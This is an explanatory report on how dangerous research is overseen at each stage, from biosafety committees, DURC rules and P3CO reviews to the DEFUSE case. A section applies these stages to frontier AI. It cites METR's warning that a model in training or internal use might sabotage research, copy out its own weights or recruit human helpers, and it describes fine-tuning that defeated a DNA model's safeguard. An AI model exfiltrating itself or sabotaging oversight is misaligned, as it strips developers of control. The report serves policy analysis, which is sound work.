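# Staged oversight of dangerous AI research, from project approval to deployment

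## Dangerous research and the stages at which it can be reviewed

Some scientific research can do great harm, either through a laboratory accident or because somebody later turns the results into a weapon. A virologist who alters a flu virus runs both risks, and so do the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Life scientists have argued about how to oversee dangerous research for fifty years. In that time, universities, funders, journals and governments have each helped decide which projects may begin, which must stop, what may be published and what may be used. Governments and AI companies now have to work out who should make the same decisions about AI, and they have borrowed much of their vocabulary from biology.

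### Three terms from biology

*Dual-use research* is research done for a good purpose whose results could also be used to do harm. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) counts knowledge and methods among those results, as well as physical products. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) mentions a typical case, in which laboratories measured how mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19 help it escape immunity. Vaccine designers want that information, but so would anyone trying to make a virus that vaccines do not stop.

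Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) observe in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that the broadest definitions of dual use include kitchen knives. US policy therefore used a narrower term, *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), for life-science research that somebody could misuse, with little change, to cause serious and widespread harm. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), a project came under review if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. Rebuilding the extinct 1918 influenza virus, as researchers did in work published in 2005, is the sort of project that meets both conditions. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping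 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced the DURC rules.

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of this work is harmless, and the dispute is about the part that makes pathogens more transmissible, harmful or resistant. In the best-known case, which came to light in 2011, two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets.

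### From Asilomar to the Fink report

In February 1975, about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift a voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different species. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, most of them agreed that the work should continue under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued these guidelines in July 1976.

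The guidelines protected laboratory staff and the surroundings from accidents but did not cover deliberate misuse. In 2004 a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink addressed that gap in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report. The committee found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began. It named seven kinds of experiment that informed scientists and doctors should discuss before anyone carries them out or, failing that, before the full details are published.

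| Experiment of concern | An example from the committee |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | A smallpox virus that resists vaccination |
| Making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs | Anthrax bacteria that survive the antibiotic ciprofloxacin |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Anthrax bacteria with an added toxin gene |
| Making a pathogen spread more easily | Changing how well a carrier, such as an insect, transmits a disease |
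| Changing which hosts a pathogen infects | Enabling an animal microbe to infect people |
| Helping a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection | Altering the gene sequences that standard tests look for |
| Making an agent or toxin usable as a weapon | Synthesizing smallpox virus |

The committee's plan for reviewing projects before they began built on the system that the NIH guidelines had created. Biosafety committees inside universities and companies already checked recombinant DNA work. Researchers would now also state on the application form whether they judged their project to fall into one of the seven classes. The local committee would approve the project or refer it to an expanded federal advisory committee, and the director of NIH might make the final decision.

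The committee wanted scientists and journals to handle review before publication themselves, and it rejected formal regulation. It also opposed a new official category of "sensitive but unclassified" findings because it thought such a vague label would scare researchers away from biodefense, which it judged a greater danger than the occasional careless paper.

The committee wanted review to start this early because, by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors may already have described the findings to colleagues or shown preliminary results at a meeting. It acknowledged that its seven classes covered only microbes and their products, and it expected the list to grow. It also warned that American oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted something similar.

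### Four decision points

Later discussions divided projects into more stages. In the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), the record of an international workshop, Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison distinguishes planning, funding, conduct, dissemination of results, and translation into products. Planning and funding both come before the work begins, so a reviewer has four occasions to step in: proposal, conduct, publication and deployment.

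At the proposal stage, the reviewer has a plan that names the organism, the methods, the people and the hoped-for result. Any harm, including from accidents, can still be prevented, and the reviewer can ask for a safer design instead of refusing outright. Refusal wastes little money. The main loss is the knowledge the experiment would have produced, which is hard to estimate because nobody knows what it would have found. The reviewer also depends on what applicants disclose, and WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not fully recognize when their own work has dual-use potential.

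Once the work is under way, reviewers can begin to judge it by interim results instead of predictions. The 2012 US policy told agencies to review progress reports as well as proposals and to count the projects of concern they found through each, which makes sense only if some hazards appear midway. A reviewer can still change the remaining experiments, tighten security or end the funding. But the lab may have already made and stored the altered organism, and the staff would know how they made it. Stopping at this stage also writes off the money and labor already spent.

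At the publication stage, the reviewer has the full result and the exact method, and can judge the danger far better than anyone could at the start. It is too late to prevent the experiment, but an editor can still limit the spread of the information by asking for cuts or declining the paper. This harms science at large, since other researchers cannot check a result without reading the method. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told the 2018 workshop that publication is the last chance to catch problems, and that a worrying manuscript on an editor's desk means that earlier oversight failed. Other participants pointed out that researchers increasingly post papers online before peer review, so editors may not get that chance.

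Reviewers have the most evidence at deployment, when they can examine a finished product, test data and perhaps a record of trial use. They can refuse the product, restrict who gets it or attach conditions to its use. Charo gave the example of stem-cell patents, whose owners could specify in every license whether the buyer might use the technology for cloning. Refusal at this stage forfeits the whole investment and keeps a useful product from people waiting for it, and it does nothing about methods already published.

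Review takes few resources early in a project, when reviewers know little about its dangers. They know more later, but by then they have less power to prevent harm, which may already have happened. The scientists at Asilomar were already aware of this problem. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ban on human germline editing, quotes one of them, Philippe Kourilsky, as saying that benefits and hazards "were locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". Nobody could learn how dangerous the new organisms were without making some, and making them was already a risk because microbes can escape and multiply.

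How serious the dilemma is depends on the kind of harm. An accidental release can happen as soon as the organism exists, so a review at publication comes too late to prevent it. Misuse by outsiders mostly becomes easier when the results circulate, and sealed laboratories do not protect against that.

When to review research also depends on whether a mistake is reversible. A few years of experience with recombinant DNA showed that the dangers were minimal, and NIH had provided for amending its guidelines as researchers learned more. Early caution had delayed the research only briefly. A mistake that causes a pandemic can't be reversed in this way. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, argue that evaluators should test AI models for pandemic-scale risks before deployment, because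 once such harm begins there may be little opportunity to stop it. Together, the two cases favor an early decision that reviewers can easily revise, at least where an error could spread.

### The same stages in AI development

AI development passes through stages similar to those in biological research, though they do not match one to one. A *research plan*, which corresponds to the proposal, sets out what a developer wants to build, with what data and how much computing power. The *training run* and the testing that goes with it correspond to conducting an experiment. A training run is one continuous process that uses large amounts of computing power to produce or improve a model.

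*Internal deployment* is a developer's own use of a model. It has no close equivalent in a virology laboratory, because the developer is using the product while still studying it. *Release* gives outsiders access to the model. If the developer runs the model as an online service, release resembles the deployment of any other product, and the developer can withdraw it. If the developer posts the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) for anyone to download, release is publication and deployment at once, and nobody can recall the copies.

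Reviewers also learn less from a research plan in AI than in biology. A virologist's proposal names an agent and an intended effect, which made a list of seven experiments workable. A general-purpose model acquires many abilities in one training run, including some that nobody intended. Grinbaum and Adomaitis nevertheless propose applying the DURC categories to language models, and they rewrite each one to fit. "Disrupts immunity", for example, becomes a concern that language models outpace the tools for recognizing machine-made text. Categories this loose would cover nearly every capable language model, so reviewers could not use them to decide which projects to examine more closely.

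Many proposals for AI oversight concentrate on the moment before release, but some of the harm can occur earlier. During training and testing, developers let a model write and run code, use software tools and attempt long tasks, and a gap in the test environment can let those actions reach real systems. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, warns that a model in internal use, or even in training, might sabotage further research, copy its own weights out of the company's computers or recruit human helpers. Tests just before release come too late to catch any of this. METR compares AI development to pathogen research, where society demands strong security long before a product is used.

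In January 2025 this was largely a forecast, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an actual case. The company had given some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and suspended that access after seeing failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also halted its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

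*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that developers usually use models internally for weeks or months before public release, and that OpenAI did so with GPT-4 for about half a year. During this period, models often have access to the company's training infrastructure, its security controls and the systems that test models for safety. A dishonest employee could misuse such a model, a thief could take the weights, or the model could pursue goals its developers did not intend.

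Outsiders see little of how AI companies use their own models internally. A biologist who wants a grant or a publication has to show the work to somebody, but a company using its own model does not. A participant in the 2018 workshop raised the same worry about private biology, some of which becomes visible only through patents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for AI companies to report on the models they use internally. The law may already cover internal use, however. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) finds that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use.

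Two kinds of AI research call for this scrutiny. The first creates a dangerous capability, often as a by-product of a useful one. Chan and colleagues cite a drug-discovery model that had learned to avoid toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that one objective, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons within hours.

The other kind deliberately produces a hazardous model to study it. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a safeguard. Chan and colleagues report that another team then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses to test the safeguard. The retrained model showed a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity, so the safeguard did not hold. The experiment was much like gain-of-function work on a virus, since the team learned about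 the hazard by creating a small version of it. A flat ban on hazardous models would have prevented the experiment and left developers with less reason to doubt a safeguard that others could undo.

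## Review boards inside research institutions

In the United States, the first people to review a risky biology experiment usually work for the same institution as the scientist who proposed it, and sit on its *institutional biosafety committee*. Since 1976, NIH has required these committees at institutions it funds for recombinant DNA research, so nearly every research university has one, as do many hospitals and biotechnology companies. Reviews of whether research could be deliberately misused came much later, and many institutions assigned them to the same people.

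### One experiment, two reviews

Suppose that in 2016 a university microbiologist wanted to know whether a small genetic change would let plague bacteria escape an experimental vaccine. Vaccine designers could use the answer, but so could someone who wanted to make a vaccine-resistant plague.

For the review dealing with accidents, the microbiologist would send the biosafety committee an application describing the organism, the procedures and the precautions. Zach Adelman, who once chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, said these applications ran 50 to 100 pages. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), Adelman gave each one to members who knew the field, or to someone at another institution if nobody on the committee did. At the meeting, members asked whether the researcher had the experience, training and laboratory space to do the work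 safely.

The committee also considers the biosafety level at which the laboratory must work. The levels run from BSL-1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to BSL-4, for often fatal agents with no vaccine or treatment. Laboratories handle plague, for example, at BSL-3. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that the institution itself chooses the level, in consultation with the lead scientist.

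The other review would deal with misuse. The 2012 DURC policy applied to federal funders. A companion policy in 2014 required universities and other funded institutions to look for DURC too, using the same agents and effects. The microbiologist would first check the project against the list of agents. Plague bacteria are on it, so the project would go to a university board, which could be the biosafety committee or a separate panel. The microbiologist would also say which of the seven effects the work might produce.

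Weakening a vaccine is one of the seven effects, so the project meets both conditions. The board would still have to judge for itself whether the danger was serious enough to count as DURC.

If so, the board would weigh the risks against the benefits. Its members might ask how much skill someone would need to misuse the work, and whether a weakened strain would answer the scientific question just as well. The university would then write a risk mitigation plan and send it to the funding agency for approval. The plan might require the weakened strain, tighter control of samples or a discussion before publication. The board would review the plan at least once a year until the work ended.

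### What the list catches and what it misses

A list of named agents is easy to apply. A microbiologist at a small college can tell whether plague is on it as readily as one at Harvard, and boards don't have to review most biology research.

But the policy did not cover scientists who made an unlisted virus more dangerous. The list included no coronaviruses, so the policy did not apply to a disputed 2022 experiment on the COVID-19 virus at Boston University.

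A list also misses dangers that nobody expects when the work starts. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, gives an example from work on the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Researchers often disable one of its genes to learn what the gene does, then put the gene back to confirm the result. Sometimes the bacterium then grows far too many of the hair-like filaments on its surface, which can be associated with greater virulence. *E. coli* is not on the list, and any board would have considered the proposal routine. A junior scientist who noticed the odd-looking bacteria might not realize there was anything to report.

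Even with a listed agent, the board has to judge what an experiment can be "reasonably anticipated" to do. The Institute for Progress' *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) urges the government to use measurements where it can, and cites the federal definition of virulent Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry. A strain counts as virulent if it scores 0.7 or more on a test of how badly it harms day-old chicks, or if one of its proteins has a sequence typical of virulent strains. A threshold like this would give every board the same answer. But the chick test requires a virus that already exists, so it is more useful for checking finished work than for judging a proposal.

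Some institutions review experiments that the DURC policy does not cover, but the practice varies widely between workplaces. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed biosafety professionals in spring 2024 and received 520 full or partial responses from the United States. Of the academic respondents who answered the question about such reviews, 52 percent said their institution conducted them, compared with 28 percent at commercial organizations. The figure was 20 percent at institutions with a single biosafety professional and 56 percent at those with five or more.

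### How well the committees have worked

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, director of the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, faxed nearly 400 biosafety committees to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings. NIH rules entitled the public to see these minutes. Field (2005) reported the results in *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, an article for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. About 80 percent of universities eventually replied, but only 45 percent of biotechnology companies. Two-thirds of the public universities and 57 percent of the private ones produced minutes that showed the committee reviewing research.

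Tulane University, which was developing vaccines against anthrax and plague, had no minutes to send, because its committee had worked by telephone and email until 2004. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii at Manoa sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted writing them from memory. According to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, the Sunshine Project rated fewer than 5 percent of the 439 committees "adequate" on public oversight.

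The survey measured openness and record-keeping, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the reviews. A committee that examined every project carefully by email would have scored as badly as one that did nothing. The Medical College of Wisconsin, for example, told the *Chronicle* that its committee had reviewed 222 projects in three and a half years, but its only documentation was a pile of approval letters. NIH officials said that many universities had misunderstood ambiguous guidelines. The agency issued two memos to clarify them, and Tulane's committee began meeting in person.

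In his next survey, Hammond came closer to checking whether the reviews had happened. The survey covered 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above. He compared three years of each committee's minutes with public databases of federal grants, looking for projects that seemed to need BSL-3. He described this work to Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007).

| What the minutes showed | Institutions |
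|---|---|
| Review of every such grant | 2 |
| Review of at least half, but not all | 11 |
| Review of fewer than half | 28 |
| Review of none | 27 |
| No such grants found | 32 |

Hammond, an advocate, found that 27 of the 68 institutions with relevant grants had minutes that recorded no review of any of those grants. Only 27 percent of the committees routinely named the organisms they discussed, so Hammond may have missed reviews that took place. A third of the committees reviewed only recombinant DNA work, which left research on unmodified pathogens without their scrutiny. This last finding does not depend on matching minutes to grants.

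Other researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that, in violation of NIH rules, many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and many approved projects without involving the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. Because the committees were reporting their own failings, they are more likely to have understated than exaggerated them.

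There is less evidence on whether different boards would identify the same projects as DURC. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in October 2024 where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed a revised DURC policy, which the government withdrew the following year. Participants found its terms so vague that they expected institutions to interpret the same rules very differently, but the policy had not yet taken effect, so this was a prediction. Neither the workshop nor the 2024 survey tested agreement directly by giving the same proposals to many boards and comparing their answers.

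The survey asked whether respondents' workplaces conducted research subject to the DURC policy, and 126 of the 520 said yes. Some of those 126 may share an employer, and the figure does not show how many projects the boards examined or flagged. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) observes that the bodies calling for such assessments had made little public about how anyone carried them out. Without figures on projects examined and flagged, outsiders cannot tell whether a board that flags nothing oversees only safe projects or is failing to look. Survey respondents rated the policy's effectiveness at reducing risk at an average of 2.80 out of 5.

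### Why local review is weak

Review boards rely on investigators to send them projects. Deciding whether an experiment could have a dangerous result takes more judgment than checking whether it uses plague bacteria, and the first person to decide is the scientist who wants to do the experiment. The Institute for Progress argues that institutions, rather than lead scientists, should be responsible for identifying dual use research of concern (DURC), and says that laboratories often fail to follow the methods they proposed for spotting it.

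Board members must also judge their colleagues. Adelman needed senior professors' approval to get tenure at Virginia Tech while chairing a committee that sometimes had to tell senior researchers their work was not safe enough. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Undark that the system has a built-in conflict of interest because the institution that will perform the research also evaluates it. He had served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and thought it worked well, but wanted an independent federal agency to enforce biosafety rules.

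Some companies sell committee review as a service. By 2022, three of them together ran more than 1,000 committees, and one charged about $6,000 a year. Members of an outside committee do not have to judge their own colleagues, but a company that often refuses projects could lose customers. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra, one of the three companies, replied that members' pay does not depend on their decisions and that rubber-stamping projects would damage the company's reputation.

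Expertise in misuse is scarce. In the 2024 survey, about 70 percent of respondents spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosafety, which concerns accidents. Only about 7 percent spent that much on biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse. Academic respondents rated financial support for DURC oversight at 2.13 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with especially dangerous agents and has the force of law.

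Nobody outside the institutions routinely checks the committees' work. NIH can withdraw funding from an institution that breaks its guidelines, or insist on approving the institution's recombinant DNA projects itself. Field reported in 2005 that NIH had cut off funds only once in about 30 years. The agency planned at the time to visit institutions, but in 2022 an NIH official, Jessica Tucker, told Undark that it did not audit committees because that was not its role as a funder.

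Biosafety professionals have asked for more authority. ABSA International (2026), their main association, urged NIH to set standards and funding for biosafety committees comparable to those for the boards that protect human subjects and laboratory animals. In one of the most popular comments in its member survey, a respondent complained of "wildly" different interpretations of laboratory safety and wanted NIH to look at how effective each committee was.

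### The case for keeping review local

Members of a local board can know the laboratory, its staff and its history, which a distant reviewer would have to learn from documents. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark attended, one member questioned whether a laboratory's procedures would keep the SARS and MERS coronaviruses from mixing. The laboratory wanted permission to study both. Local staff are also close enough to notice when an experiment changes course, as in Gillum's *E. coli* example.

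Local boards can be fast, too. Advarra aimed to review proposals within six business days. In Boston, a city committee must also approve all BSL-3 and BSL-4 work. A Boston University official said this could slow research without necessarily making anyone safer. The city's health commission replied that its inspections provided assurance that federal oversight alone could not.

Boards also need scientists to be candid with them. Emmett Barkley, a member of the Fink committee, warned in 2005 that turning the guidelines into regulations might make scientists less open. Philip Chandler, who chaired the biosafety committee at the Medical College of Georgia, wanted a law anyway, arguing that people who like to ignore guidelines would have to follow rules.

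Researchers at Virginia Tech had grown used to rubber-stamp approval from the review committee until NIH found that the committee was not working properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman became convinced that a committee can be effective if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university, though at Virginia Tech it took outside pressure to get the committee working.

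### A national board that could only advise

The Fink committee had wanted a national board to advise local committees on general policy and particular cases. The government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in March 2004, but had not named its members a year later. The board has up to 25 voting members, drawn from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and it reports to the US health secretary. It helped establish DURC as a category, and in 2016 it recommended how the government should evaluate gain-of-function proposals. It had no power to approve or stop an experiment, and the 2014 policy required mitigation plans to go to the funding agency rather than the board.

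The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity is best known for its votes on whether journals should publish the H5N1 ferret studies. The article *H5N1* concludes that the board was not "an exemplary model" for handling such questions. Its members had sworn to keep the manuscripts confidential, so they could not respond to the leaks or correct the reporting errors that damaged the board's credibility. The article proposes replacing the board with an autonomous presidential commission and adding new requirements for funding agencies, researchers and institutions.

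### Germany's committees cover every discipline

Germany also debated whether to rely on scientists to police themselves. The German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, recommended national legislation on dual use research of concern (DURC). The German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, preferred self-governance through ethics committees (Salloch, 2018, *The dual use of research ethics committees*).

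Germany's committees for security-relevant research cover every discipline, including computer science. A US biosafety committee has no reason to review a machine-learning project that involves no biological material, whereas a German committee can ask whether somebody could misuse the software. But computer science has no equivalent of the list of 15 biological agents used to identify projects that need review, so the committees rely even more on researchers to recognize the danger themselves. Salloch argues that professional self-governance does not adequately protect against misuse.

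### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

On August 19, 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines that created the US committees. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules beyond genetic engineering to toxins, prions, and unmodified pathogens that cause disease in people. That would close the gap Hammond found at a third of the high-containment institutions. The policy would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH doesn't fund.

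The draft would let one member or a small group approve certain low-risk work on the committee's behalf, such as research with well-characterized cell lines, so committees would spend less time on routine work. The current guidelines forbid this, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026). Riskier projects would still go to the full committee. Some work on new agents without an established risk classification would also need approval from NIH, according to a summary of the draft by CITI Program, a training provider. An approval would last up to three years, and researchers would have to return to the committee before making any change that could affect safety.

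The draft would also make the committees easier for outsiders to monitor. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* already requires them to post the minutes of every meeting held since June 2025, so outsiders no longer have to request those minutes. Under the draft, institutions would use a standard template for minutes and also post their incident reports, which outsiders must currently request under the Freedom of Information Act. Institutions would have to notify NIH of certain serious incidents within 24 hours. Starting research without the committee's approval would be a reportable violation.

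Every institution would need NIH to approve its written assurance that it complies with the policy, and to renew that approval at least every four years. Covered research could not go ahead without this approval. This is a stronger check than the current system, in which institutions register their committees and update the membership each year. Still, an assurance is the institution's own description of its procedures, and outsiders would learn more from the published minutes about whether it follows them.

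The NIH biosafety draft deals mainly with accidents. A separate federal policy from July 2026 bars funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires its own institutional review entities. NIH took comments on the draft until October 19, 2026, and the new rules would take effect six months after it publishes a final version. They would still not cover companies that receive no NIH money, and NIH asked for ideas for encouraging such organizations to comply voluntarily.

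## Screening by funders and central government boards

NIH can set rules for university biosafety committees because it pays for so much of the research they review. A funder can also read each proposal itself and decline to pay for the dangerous ones. Scientists already describe their plans in detail to win a grant, so screening for danger adds a step to an existing review. The funder does not employ the applicant, and it can attach conditions to a grant and stop paying if the scientist ignores them.

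However, funders have a stake in the research they review. An institute set up to support research on infectious disease, for example, wants that research to happen. The US government has therefore tried adding a second review above the funding agency.

### The P3CO framework

NIH had funded the H5N1 ferret experiments, and the dispute over them led to a pause in 2014 in funding for similar work. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO), a review process to replace the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs, adopted its own P3CO framework that December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), no other department developed such a process.

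The framework covered *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that probably spreads widely and uncontrollably among people and probably causes serious illness or death. It is enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or virulent. The definition excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and the framework exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development.

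A proposal first had to pass NIH's ordinary scientific review. If it did well, a program officer at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research of this kind, checked whether the framework might apply. Doubtful cases went to a committee inside the institute. The committee could refer the proposal to HHS, but applicants could also change or remove the worrying experiments, or submit a different proposal.

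At HHS, a group of officials judged the referred proposal against eight criteria. They asked whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the potential benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question as well. They also considered whether the laboratory could work safely and respond quickly to an accident. The group then sent a recommendation to NIH, which did not have to follow it and made the final decision on funding and its conditions.

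HHS reviewed only four projects while the framework was in force, according to the *Research Reviews* web page of ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the process. Two were bird flu projects first funded by NIH in 2013 and interrupted by the 2014 pause. The reviewers accepted both with changes in 2018, and NIAID released the money in 2019. The reviewers found the enhancement work in the other two projects, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. NIAID funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one.

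The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gave a different account of the 2019 case in *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023). According to the report, the reviewers found the project acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH then funded a revised version without the enhanced pathogens. In both accounts, the enhancement work was not funded.

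Four projects is very few given that, according to GAO's *HHS Should Publicly Share More Information on How Risk Is Assessed* (2026), NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year on the agents listed in the DURC policies. But the count understates the framework's influence by an unknown amount, because scientists could drop an experiment before NIAID referred it. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS did not publish figures even for projects that applicants withdrew after referral.

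### What the auditors found

In a January 2023 review, GAO compared the framework with five elements of effective oversight that it had earlier applied to nuclear safety: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. It found shortcomings in the first two.

The HHS group could review only what a funding agency sent it, and agencies had to send research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. Nobody had defined that phrase, and one expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". If a virologist thought a mutation had a 60 percent chance of making a virus spread more easily, the funding agency would have to send the project to HHS under the first reading but not the second.

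HHS officials conceded that a clearer standard would help. NIH officials told the auditors that the criteria were already clear, although NIAID had written its own guidance, in which it told staff to refer a project when in doubt.

HHS also kept the review group's membership secret, so GAO could not judge whether the group had the expertise it needed. Officials said staff had received threats because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted the need to protect them but pointed out that HHS could describe the members' qualifications without naming anyone.

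The evidence on enforcement was better. For both projects that NIAID funded after review, the grant conditions matched the group's recommendations, including extra reporting, even though NIH could have ignored the advice.

GAO's auditors could do less about research that HHS did not fund, because the framework applied only to applications for HHS money. The DURC policies covered privately funded work only at institutions that also received federal life-science funding, and the Federal Select Agent Program covered other private laboratories only if they handled a listed agent. White House officials could not tell GAO how much enhanced-pathogen research was privately funded. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, though most of that work may be harmless.

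In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about planned work that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. This revealed a gap in oversight, because the virus was not a listed agent. CDC did not want to list the virus itself because the reporting rules would have slowed testing and treatment during the pandemic. That November it listed only hybrids made in the laboratory by adding genetic material from the 2003 SARS virus to the COVID-19 virus.

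GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about its reviews. By December 2025 HHS had done neither, GAO reported.

### DEFUSE and the limits of a refusal

The HHS framework did not bind DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so DARPA had to judge a disputed coronavirus project for itself. In March 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied animal viruses, asked DARPA for $14.2 million for DEFUSE, a project aimed at stopping bat coronaviruses from spreading to people.

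EcoHealth Alliance's *Project DEFUSE* proposed collecting SARS-related viruses from bats in Asia and studying their *spike proteins*, which a coronavirus uses to attach to cells. The applicants planned to insert these proteins into two known bat viruses, then infect mice engineered to resemble humans in relevant ways to see whether they developed a disease like SARS. Later they would test immune-boosting treatments in bat caves. The proposal states that the virus work was exempt from dual-use and gain-of-function concerns because it started from bat viruses instead of the SARS virus.

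DARPA rejected the proposal. The most detailed account of its reasons is *Rejection of DEFUSE Project Proposal*, a summary by DRASTIC, a group of online investigators that published the project documents in 2021. According to the summary, two of three reviewers saw value in the project's aim and praised the team's experience. But DARPA officials thought the work might count as gain-of-function or dual-use research, and the proposal neither assessed those risks nor included a plan for managing them. Their scientific objections included missing detail on statistical methods and doubts that the vaccines would protect against the variety of viruses in the caves.

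DARPA did not rule out funding parts of the project later if the applicants supplied a risk plan. The summary does not show that DARPA rejected the project for safety reasons alone. It also mixes DARPA's findings with DRASTIC's own views. The Washington Examiner's *Daszak’s coronavirus grant was rejected by Pentagon over ‘gain of function’ concerns* attributed a worry about danger to local communities to the Pentagon, but the summary presents it as DRASTIC's own assessment.

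DARPA funded other teams, including one led by the University of California, Davis, that received $9.37 million, according to DRASTIC's *Project DEFUSE* (2021). But declining to pay for an experiment does not make it illegal. Applicants can approach another agency, a foundation or a foreign government, or use money they already have. According to a letter from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2024), EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, presented the idea for DEFUSE to officials from numerous federal agencies in January 2018. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, in *American scientists misled Pentagon on research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology*, asks whether the scientists went ahead without DARPA's money. Daszak has insisted that nobody carried out the experiments.

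A proposal's outcome could depend on which agency received it, because NIH had already taken a different view of similar methods. It was funding EcoHealth research in which scientists put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into WIV1, one of the two bat viruses named in the DEFUSE proposal. NIH officials told GAO that this grant fell outside the P3CO framework because nobody had shown that the newly found bat viruses could infect people, and because they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans.

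Funders can reduce this problem by asking applicants the same questions. In Britain, two public research councils and a large charity, the Wellcome Trust, have had a joint policy on the misuse of research since 2005. Applicants must consider whether somebody could misuse their work, and the funders ask outside referees and funding committees to look for the same risk. Wellcome's participation extends the screening to some non-government money, which American policies mostly don't cover, but the three funders can refuse only their own grants.

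### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that would have merged the DURC and P3CO rules. It extended DURC review to every agent in the Federal Select Agent Program and created a second category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which required review by the institution, the funding agency and, where applicable, the agency's parent department. The new definition applied to any starting organism, so even a harmless bat virus would count if the experiment might turn it into a serious threat. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

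The replacement, dated July 20, 2026, bans funding for a category that the earlier policies had only sent for review. *Dangerous gain-of-function research* (DGOF) is work with a biological agent that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating *mirror organisms*, microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
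2. disrupting a helpful immune response or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
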